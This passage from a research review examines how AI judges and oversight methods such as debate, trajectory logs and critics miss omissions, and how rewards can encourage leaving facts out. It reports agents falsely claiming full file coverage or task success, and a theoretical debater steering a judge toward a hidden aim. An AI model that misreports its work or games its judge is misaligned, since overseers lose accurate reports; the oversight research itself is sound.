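- a *date control*, which cites the old RFC on a date before the new one existed, and so is correct
- a *decoy*, which cites an older RFC from another pair, where the newer one only updated it, so that the older one is still in force

The correct answers show which judges catch faults by crude means. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, that a newer document had replaced the cited one. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was mostly rejecting old documents.

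The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both RFCs, without any sentence that stated the replacement, so they had to infer it. In most conditions they also saw one line from the amendment record. Shah and colleagues deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from this record, and for those 24 the line listed the old RFC as "in force". Their baseline, a lookup with no language model, flags whatever the record lists as replaced. It catches all 48 faults with the complete record and 24 with the incomplete one.

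Given the complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 faults, about the same as the lookup. The table shows how many of the 24 faults missing from the damaged record they caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | With "in force" | With "no replacement recorded" | With "in force", headed as an unverified note | With "in force" and a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
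| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer of these faults with the "in force" line than without it, and no judge given the line caught a fault it had missed from the texts alone. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge raised no objection at all.

The judges apparently took the missing entry to mean that no replacement existed. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which is true, restored few of the lost catches. So an omission in the record was enough to mislead them, even without a false statement.

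Across all 48 faults, the damaged record made the judges miss more than it helped them catch. GPT-5.5 caught 46 from the texts alone and 33 with the record. Gemini caught 43 from the texts alone and 25 with the record, one more than the lookup caught by itself. These counts suggest that it would be better to run the lookup separately and show the judge only the texts. Accepting every flag from either the lookup or the judge would have caught 47 of the 48 faults, whether the judge was Gemini or GPT-5.5. However, Shah and colleagues didn't test this combination, and it would keep all the false alarms the judge raises from the texts alone.

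### How much should a missing entry count?

Trusting the record isn't unreasonable in itself. Suppose the texts alone give odds of $o$ that the newer document replaced the older one. The record lists a share $c$ of all replacements, its gaps have nothing to do with what the texts show, and it never lists a replacement that didn't happen. If it lists none for this document, the odds fall to

$$o\,(1 - c)$$

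If the texts make a replacement 95% likely, the odds are 19 to 1. When the record lists 99% of replacements, a missing entry cuts those odds to 0.19 to 1, or 16%, and the judge should pass the answer. When the record lists only half of them, as in this test, the odds are still 9.5 to 1, or about 90%, and the judge should object. The judges had no way to know the share of replacements listed, $c$, and nothing in the basic prompt suggested that the record had gaps.

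The warning gave them some of this information and restored most of the catches that Gemini and GPT-5.5 had lost. Presenting the record as an unverified note did the same. Claude also returned to its text-only level, but it had lost only eight catches, too few for the recovery to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Gemma recovered little with either change.

The false alarms returned along with the catches. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 decoys with the "in force" line, 8 with the warning, 10 with the unverified note, and 8 from the texts alone. Gemini's counts were 0, 6, 4 and 6. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges switched from the record to the texts without weighing one against the other, since the record is correct about the decoys. That doesn't follow, because the line reads "in force" for both decoys and missing replacements, so a judge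 that gives it less weight has to become more likely to flag both.

The judges may also have detected the conflict but been unable to report it, because their form didn't list it as a reason. When Shah and colleagues added that option in an exploratory run, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. Gemini had apparently been passing answers despite detecting a conflict between the record and the texts. It remains unclear whether the other three detected one.

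This test covers only one kind of error, one collection of documents and 48 replacements. Deleting a second random set of 24 entries produced the same pattern (Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4 and Claude from 19 to 12), but half of that set overlapped with the first. In the pilot, Claude had kept 10 of its 11 catches, so the ranking of the judges could easily change. New RFCs also tend to repeat much of the abstract of the RFC they replace, which makes replacements unusually easy to infer from the texts. A contract amendment may look nothing like the original contract, and a judge would then catch less from the texts alone.

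### An agent's report on its own work

When an agent writes a final report on its own work, that record can have the same kind of gap. The report might leave out a failed test, a skipped check or a file the agent never opened.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service's code, and to report the scope of their review. A program then checked each agent's action log to see which files it had read, counting a file as read if even one distinctive line from it appeared. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

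Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed full coverage, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. The mix differed a lot between models. All 36 of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports falsely claimed full coverage, while 54 of Grok-4.6's 62 didn't mention the gap. A false claim at least gives a judge that sees only the report a statement to question.

The unread files mattered because the researchers had planted defects in them. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that didn't mention the unread files and 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew not to rely on the review.

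These rates come from only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding, so the rates probably overstate how often agents leave files unread in everyday use. But a similar problem occurs in other kinds of work. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, three setups wrongly reported success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts.

Smyth and colleagues classified the reports using a judge that saw each report and the list of files the agent had read, but not the full log. That list was all the judge needed to determine which files the agent had read.

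### Report, final state or full log

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared a judge that sees only the final reply with one that sees every step. The agent worked at a simulated customer-support desk, where a written procedure required it to check that a customer was eligible before issuing a refund. Mohammadi copied correct runs and planted one fault in each copy. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing the refund without the eligibility check, left the reply unchanged.

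Shown only the customer's request and the reply, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. Each faulty run had the same reply as its sound twin, and the judge flagged both equally often, so its flags don't show that it detected the faults. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the range dropped to 20% to 26%, again with no difference between the twins.

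The same model caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of 100 sound runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. When it saw every step but was asked only to judge the reply, it caught 138. To catch every fault, the judge needed both the full log and instructions to check each step.

A log has no entry for a step that never happened, so a skipped eligibility check is missing from the log too. The judge could catch the skipped check because it also had the written procedure, which worked like a fact list.

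The judge was much worse at comparing the reply with the log. Mohammadi added a false promise to 50 replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the log, and the judge that checked every step flagged only nine. It also did less well on faults that nobody had planted. When a model ran the support desk, a rule-based checker found that the agent had stopped too early in 13 of 60 runs. The judge with the log flagged six of those 13, and the reply-only judge flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the judge with the log flagged four. These results come from one simulated desk and a small open model, so stronger judges may do better.

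Many agent benchmarks score only the final state, such as whether the database contains the right refund, and ignore both the reply and the log. This catches an agent that claims a refund it never issued, but not one that skipped a check, because the database ends up the same either way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much such scoring misses on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. They gave GPT-5 each full transcript, the company's policy and the expected solution, and it found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, depending on the agent and the type of service.

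Counting only runs without violations also changed the ranking. In retail, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%.

Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed a violation in about 94% to 95% of them. Their judge therefore rarely flagged a run wrongly, but they didn't check the runs it had passed, so nobody knows how many violations it missed. Some of the violations it found may also have been minor, because a single misstatement of policy was enough to disqualify a run.

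Other judges missed many failures despite having full transcripts. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used a later version of the same benchmark to study agents that claim to have completed an action when the database shows otherwise. These false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail. Five judges were tested with several prompts, and none distinguished these runs from real successes with an AUC above 0.65. If only a tenth of all runs could be flagged, the best judge would find 13% of the false claims. A simple classifier based on word frequencies would find 72%, although it needed labelled examples from similar tasks.

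Advani attributes the judges' failure to the agents' confident closing messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, an AUC of 0.64 with the closing message removed, compared with 0.58 with it included. Judges of the amendment record also did better without an unreliable assurance, but the effect here is small, and one of the five judges did slightly worse without the message. The judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also well behind current models.

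A second experiment in the same study is harder to interpret. Judges assessed whether agents had completed their tasks, and the score measured how well their answers separated false claims of success from honest admissions of failure. The agents had failed in both cases, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score no better than chance. The low scores (at most 0.54) don't show that the judges were bad at recognising failure.

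A judge can also inspect the final state directly. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 agent runs from web research, databases and files, and office software. For the database, file and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions so the judge could explore the result with tools. Across the benchmark, access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini's F1 rose most on PowerPoint tasks, from 45.1 to 76.3, presumably because it is hard to tell from a list of clicks how a slide turned out.

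Shi and colleagues tested two models with and without tools, and both scored about 13 points higher with them. They also conclude that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them, but their figures don't quite support this, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them.

### What a record must contain to answer a question

Even a complete list of actions isn't enough to judge a run if the judge isn't given the agent's instruction. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer tasks, withheld the user's instruction from one judge. That judge passed 98.9% of the runs that matched their instruction and 98.9% of the runs that had been paired with a different instruction.

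Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define a log broadly to include the agent's instructions and tools, each step with its result, the final submission, and how the grader reached its score. In their example, an agent fixes a bug, either by understanding the problem or by copying the fix from the project's version history. The outcome is the same either way, so the evaluator needs the steps to see which it did, and the instructions to decide whether copying was allowed.

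Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this idea into a general test, the evidentiary-adequacy criterion. Let $D$ be a yes-or-no question about particular events and $E$ the record. The record can answer the question only if some procedure $f$ gives

$$f(E) = D$$

in every case the question covers. This is the same requirement that Kumar and colleagues place on a digest, applied to legal findings.

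In one of Janssen's examples, two agents work at the same firm. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Suppose the log shows that A opened a document and that B sent a message five minutes later. Both actions were permitted, and the log would look the same whether B's message drew on the document or on a newspaper article.

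To establish whether confidential information reached the traders, a judge needs a record that classifies the events, showing that the document was confidential and that the trading desk wasn't allowed to have its contents. The record must also show how the events are related, in this case whether the message was derived from the document. For other questions, the relation might be authority or timing, such as whether an agent's permission was still valid when the agent used it. A tamper-proof log that lacks both the classification and the relation can prove that nobody altered the entries, but not whether the information leaked.

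The argument is close to true by definition, because Janssen assumes a bare log that lacks exactly these features. It is still useful for working out, before an agent starts, which questions people won't be able to answer from its log. Janssen has designed an experiment in which one panel of experts would get a bare log, a second would get a log with relations, and a third would get a log with relations and categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial for such cases. The July 2026 report has no results yet.

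In the amendment record, "no replacement recorded" can mean either that nobody has replaced the document or that nobody entered its replacement. A record that distinguished "checked, none found" from "not checked" would at least show the judge when to rely on the texts. The allergy heading in a clinic's template serves the same purpose.

Janssen stresses that the criterion is necessary but not sufficient. A record can have all the right categories and relations and still be incomplete, selectively compiled or false.

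## Does debate bring omitted facts to the judge?

A judge that can't tell whether its record has gaps may get help from a debater whose role is to expose them. In a debate about the scribe's note on the cough, an opponent that has read the transcript can point out that the note doesn't mention the patient feeling hot.

The judge then only has to check whether the remark is in the transcript and missing from the note, whereas Chen and colleagues' reviewers had to identify the missing item themselves.

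In a debate, though, the opponent rather than the judge has to find the missing fact, and it may be no better at finding it. An opponent that reads the transcript the way Fox and colleagues' plain judges did will seldom have an omission to point out, unless the prospect of winning makes it search harder or it has a better method, such as a fact list.

### Why a rival might reveal the missing fact

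A single seller reveals everything only if buyers treat silence as bad news, and many buyers don't. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) modeled competition between informed parties who can withhold information but can't lie. Competition alone doesn't guarantee that a trusting judge will decide correctly. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a judge that believes whatever they prove, and suspects nothing about the rest, can reach the decision it would make with all the facts.

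Let $w$ be the true situation, $d^*(w)$ the decision a fully informed judge would make, and $u_i(d, w)$ how much party $i$ likes decision $d$. The interests are opposed in the required sense if

$$\text{for every } d \neq d^*(w) \text{ there is a party } i \text{ with } u_i(d^*(w), w) > u_i(d, w)$$

Suppose the judge is about to make a wrong decision. Some party would prefer the right one and can bring it about by proving all the facts. A wrong decision therefore can't be final while that party can still speak.

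A debate between two possible answers, one of them right, always meets this condition because one debater benefits if the right answer wins. The condition fails when neither debater argues for the right answer. Suppose one debater recommends sildenafil and the other recommends tadalafil, a similar drug, for a man who takes nitroglycerin. Both drugs are dangerous with nitroglycerin, so neither debater gains by mentioning the danger. The judge will hear them argue about which drug works longer, but won't hear that the man should take neither.

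For debate to reveal an omission, then, somebody must know the missing fact, gain from revealing it and be able to prove it. The judge must also accept the proof. Small losses at each step add up. If an opponent notices 80% of the important omissions, raises 90% of those, can prove 90% of the ones it raises, and convinces the judge 90% of the time, the judge will catch

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 58\%$$

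These numbers are invented, but the first is probably the hardest to achieve. An opponent with the same incomplete transcript as the scribe can't notice what the microphone missed.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Real debaters can lie, so researchers testing debate gave them a way to prove what a text contains. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each with one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers before a judge who hadn't. Most of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were genuine.

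For comparison, they ran consultancies, in which one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. They doubled the consultant's character limits so that the judge could see as much text per round as in a debate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Their quotation tool marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story. The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer.

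| What the judge had | Human debaters, human judges | AI debaters, human judges | AI debaters, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Not tested | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| Whole story | About 92.5% (estimate) | At least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

Debate raised judges' accuracy most of the way from guessing to what they could expect with access to the whole story. The comparisons are imperfect because Khan and colleagues took the 60% for human judges from a separate set of questions, and the 89% comes from people in an earlier study. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no real difference between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), apparently because GPT-4 was bad at both choosing quotations and defending wrong answers.

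Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Consultants argue without an opponent, so a skilled one can use that skill to hide things from the judge.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks and four judge models. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. Debate again beat both consultancy and answering without help, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

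In tasks where the judge could already see everything, such as maths and logic problems, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly. This suggests that debate helped with the stories mainly by giving the judge evidence it lacked, so showing the judge the source, where possible, is the better first step. An opponent might still be useful after that, because judges with the source still overlook omissions. It could direct the judge's attention to a passage the judge has already read, but Kenton and colleagues didn't test debate with judges that had the source.

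### What a verified quotation proves

Verifying a quotation confirms that the words are in the source, but not that they are representative of it or that nothing nearby changes their meaning. Suppose the patient with the cough says "I'm allergic to penicillin" and then "at least, my mother always said so, but the hospital tested me and it was negative." An opponent who quotes only the first part can support a misleading complaint about the note with a verified quotation. The judge will see the negative test result only if the other side quotes the rest.

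The tool also can't verify that something is absent. The opponent can quote one line to prove that the patient feels hot, but the note's defender can't quote anything to prove that the patient said nothing else important. This helps in finding omissions, because the side that needs to show a missing fact can prove its case.

Quoting more of the story didn't protect judges from a one-sided selection. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted about 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together. By the end, consultancies had revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debates 3.5%. Judges were still less accurate in consultancies, and when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, they accepted it 40% of the time.

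In a separate test with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge, Khan and colleagues removed either the quotations or the arguments. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, which let a debater on the wrong side invent a story to support its answer. It was most accurate with quotations alone, so the arguments apparently helped the wrong side more than the right one. Some AI judges also believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

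### How often did the decisive evidence stay hidden?

All of these accuracy figures measure whether the judge picked the right answer, not whether it learned what one side had left out. A judge can pick correctly without seeing the decisive passage, just as DeLucia and colleagues' judges sometimes rejected an incomplete medical answer for a reason unrelated to the omission.

The error analyses come closest to measuring omissions. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges and noted what had contributed to each. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Judges asked questions, but the consultants could quote passages that seemed to support their answer and avoid the ones that refuted it. As with a note that doesn't mention allergies, when no contrary evidence appeared, the judge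 couldn't tell whether it had been left out or didn't exist.

In debates, the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the errors. Often the debater left out a line from the story that would have settled the question.

Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Multiplying these rates by the shares above gives a rough estimate that hidden or unused evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in 16% of all consultancies and 8% of all debates. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters, which used similar categories, gives about 14% and 7%. So debate seems to have halved the rate of these wrong verdicts in both experiments.

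In debates, though, the remaining omissions occurred because one side failed to notice the decisive passage, rather than because the other concealed it. Better debaters might reduce these omissions further, since finding the passage takes skill. The estimate covers only wrong verdicts, so it misses sessions in which the judge never saw the decisive passage but guessed correctly.

Neither team planted omissions, and none of the other debate experiments described below included them. A direct test would be easy to set up with Fox and colleagues' pairs of notes. An opponent would read the transcript and either criticise the note or accept it, and the judge's detection and false-alarm rates would show whether the opponent had helped. Scoring the facts named as missing would also show whether the judge had rejected a note for the right omission.

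### One critic, heard once

An opponent doesn't have to object every time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Hidden tests or answers determined which solutions were right.

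The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. A team of models also reviewed the judges' responses, or samples of them, for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Correct verdicts the judge had checked: consultancy | Correct verdicts the judge had checked: debate |
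|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points, which is probably the better estimate.

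Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions for a gain. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge working alone. Those judges also checked less when they had a critic, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were testimony. The study had only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it can't show which matters more.

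Both conditions seem relevant to omissions. A judge that accepts a critic's complaint without checking it will accept an invented omission as readily as a real one. A critic that is no better than the judge at noticing gaps will approve the same incomplete notes. Most of the critics' errors were of this second kind, as they endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to right ones.

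The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. In the three pairings that showed a gain, removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts and left the scores about the same. A good objection to a program is often an input on which it fails, and a judge willing to run through that input doesn't need to hear the argument again. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three, even when the judge couldn't see the article.

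For a missing fact, one statement could also be enough if it includes the quotation. A reply would still matter if the quotation is out of context, as with the penicillin test. The programming tasks probably include some omissions, such as a program that doesn't handle an empty list, but the study counted only whether the judge was right about the whole solution.

This procedure is also less adversarial than a real debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about this work on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the procedure was really a grader with extra scaffolding. The authors agreed that it isn't adversarial. So we can't infer much from the results about critics that try to mislead the judge.

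The reader also questioned F1, which can rise even when the judge gets no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 90% of them at random has a macro-F1 of about 0.40, while one that accepts half at random gets 0.50. A critic could therefore raise the score just by making an overly generous judge stricter. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation here, because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more correct ones.

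### Can debate change a judge's mind?

A judge may also disregard a newly revealed fact because it already has an opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Around half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The judges chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

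Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but stayed about the same after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group's lower starting point may explain part of its larger gain. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with accuracy rising from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and slipping from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

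Debate raised accuracy for some AI judges and lowered it for others. Without instructed beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. On items where the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

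The paper's title is therefore too sweeping about AI models, since some of them did improve. Judges that already get 85% to 90% right also have less room to improve than people who start near chance. A model told to believe something may not behave like a person who actually believes it.

The debaters in this experiment relied on what they had learned in training and had no source that the judge lacked. The study measured only which statement the judge chose, so it can't show whether judges changed their minds because one debater supplied a fact that the other had left out.

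### When the two sides reach agreement

Two models that disagree can try to resolve their disagreement instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 620 expert-level questions that two strong models had answered differently, with one of the answers correct. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then read the exchange and answered the question.

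| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, with no interaction | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Reading two independent arguments worked better than reading the models' rebuttals of each other, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add little.

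The 62.1% may give a misleading impression of the judge's ability, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. In the runs reported in detail, the judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always following the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a judge wouldn't normally know which model was stronger.

Sometimes both models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. One pair did this so often on the hardest questions that disagreement resolution scored only about 38%, compared with about 57% for the two separate arguments. The advantage over debate also disappeared with a stronger judge.

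Agreement is particularly risky for omissions. If both models miss the fact that the patient feels hot, they will quickly agree that the note is complete, and a judge that follows them will pass it. Requiring one side to attack the note could at least prompt that side to reread the transcript. Jiang and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't show which arrangement would find more missing facts.

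### Winning with selected truths

A debate can produce the right verdict and still leave the judge badly informed, because each side selects the facts it presents. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models argue about who committed a fictional crime. Both can draw on the same fixed pool of evidence, and neither may invent anything. Each opens with true facts that favour its side, so the judge begins with two accurate accounts that emphasise different parts of the story, and may never hear a fact that helps neither side.

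Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom mathematically. They distinguish a debater's official aim, winning, from a hidden aim, such as conveying something that the judge didn't ask about. Let $\Phi$ be the debater's probability of winning and $\Psi$ its success at the hidden aim. The debater can choose the strategy that maximises

$$\Phi + \lambda \Psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi \ge \gamma$$

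where $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to the hidden aim and $\gamma$ is the lowest chance of winning it will accept. If several honest arguments would win, the rules of the debate don't determine which one it uses, and it can pick the one that best serves the hidden aim.

One example is a debate about a long computation. One debater estimates the probability of each step's result, its opponent can challenge any estimate, and the verifier checks only the challenged one. The check has to allow for small errors, so the debater can shift its estimates slightly in a chosen direction without losing. Each shift reveals very little, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Comparing estimates across several rounds makes a persistent shift easier to detect, though it takes the verifier more work. This limits the strategy but doesn't rule out others.

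The result comes from a theoretical model, not an experiment with AI debaters, and it concerns biased estimates and extra information, not missing facts. But a judge can also reach the correct verdict without being well informed when the debate is about omissions. Suppose a medical note omits that the patient feels hot, has a penicillin allergy, and recently stopped taking a medicine. The opponent proves that the allergy is missing, and the judge correctly rejects the note. The opponent has won and has no reason to mention the other two omissions, even if it knows about them.

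Rewarding the opponent for every omission the judge confirms would give it a reason to continue. But the opponent would also have a reason to list trivial omissions, such as the patient's remarks about parking, so the judge would need a way to decide which missing facts matter.

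## What happens when systems are corrected or trained by a judge that misses omissions?

Developers may train a writer on a judge's verdicts or make it revise until the judge stops objecting. If the judge catches false statements far more often than omissions, both methods encourage the writer to leave out doubtful facts.

### When it pays to leave a fact out

Suppose a judge catches 51% of false statements and 8% of omissions, and every fault it catches costs the writer one point. A scribe has picked up something about a penicillin allergy from a noisy recording and believes with probability $p$ that the patient reported one. If the scribe writes it down, the statement is false with probability $1-p$, so the expected loss is $0.51(1-p)$. If it leaves the allergy out, the note lacks a real allergy with probability $p$, so the expected loss is $0.08p$. Writing it down pays only if

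$$0.08\,p > 0.51\,(1-p) \;\iff\; p > \frac{0.51}{0.59} \approx 0.86$$

A scribe that gives the allergy an 80% chance of being real would lose 0.102 points on average by mentioning it and 0.064 by leaving it out. The scribe would therefore omit an allergy that is probably real.

In general, the threshold is $d_c/(d_c+d_o)$, where $d_c$ and $d_o$ are the detection rates for commissions and omissions. If the two rates are equal, the threshold is 50%. Both rates in the example come from Fox and colleagues' tests of plain judges, but they were measured on different texts and with different false-alarm rates, so the 86% is only an illustration.

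If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of true statements, the threshold rises to 94%. If it flags 8% or more, including a fact never improves the expected score. Developers could bring the threshold without false alarms back down to 50% by penalizing omissions 6.4 times as heavily as false statements, but that would also multiply the penalty for every mistaken complaint about an omission.

A real scribe has a third option, which is to write "possible penicillin allergy, please confirm". A language model can learn to act as if it had calculated expected losses without doing so, because training makes whatever earns more reward more common.

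### Rewards that only punish errors

Some rewards for factual accuracy give omissions no weight, which raises the threshold to 100%. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a reward by using reinforcement learning to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In this method, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

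One reward was 1 if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. Another depended only on how much of a checklist of key points the answer covered. Other models had written the checklist for each question. A third reward weighted the two equally. The table shows results on questions that came with a document, averaged over two judges. Coverage runs from 0 to 1.

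| Reward | Qwen: answers with no unsupported sentence | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims per answer | DeepSeek: answers with no unsupported sentence | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 0.60 | 9.5 | 37% | 0.62 | 18.4 |
| Support only | 81% | 0.43 | 4.6 | 76% | 0.42 | 7.4 |
| Coverage only | 25% | 0.85 | 28.4 | 29% | 0.86 | 32.2 |
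| Half and half | 61% | 0.72 | 13.8 | 78% | 0.73 | 16.5 |

With the support-only reward, both models made far fewer unsupported statements, but they also made fewer than half as many claims and covered less of what the question called for. The table may understate the effect, because the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly in early runs that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

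The loss of coverage depends on the model and the task. The DeepSeek model also covered less on general factual questions and on biographies written from a supplied article, but Qwen's coverage hardly changed on either. Most of the drop in Qwen's overall average, from 0.459 to 0.334, comes from biographies written from memory. Coverage on those biographies fell sharply under every reward, including the one based only on coverage, so the support reward can't be the main cause of that drop.

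Rewarding precision, the share of claims that are correct, creates a similar incentive. Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be right than the average claim already there, so the answer with the highest expected precision is the single claim most likely to be right. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a test of five training methods on the same base model. The untrained model wrote biographies with an average of 27.6 claims and a precision of 35.1%. After training with FAITH, it averaged 0.6 claims per biography, yet its precision of 37.4% was the highest of all. The collapse came from FAITH's training on very short answers rather than from a precision reward, but the precision score still didn't reveal it.

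Training for accuracy doesn't always remove useful content. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 if its answer contradicted none of the retrieved documents and 0 if it contradicted any. The model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the lost claims were false. This is consistent with the incentive calculation, because a model that drops its least certain claims loses little if most of those claims are wrong. A writer that is usually right, such as a scribe with a clear transcript, would lose more.

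The result also depended on a second training term, which penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model learned to earn the reward with short, uninformative answers.

Answering "I don't know" to a short question is equivalent to leaving a fact out of a longer answer. After the same training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in a test about little-known facts. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and its correct answers also fell slightly. Users can see when the model declines to answer, but they can't tell from a biography alone that a fact is missing.

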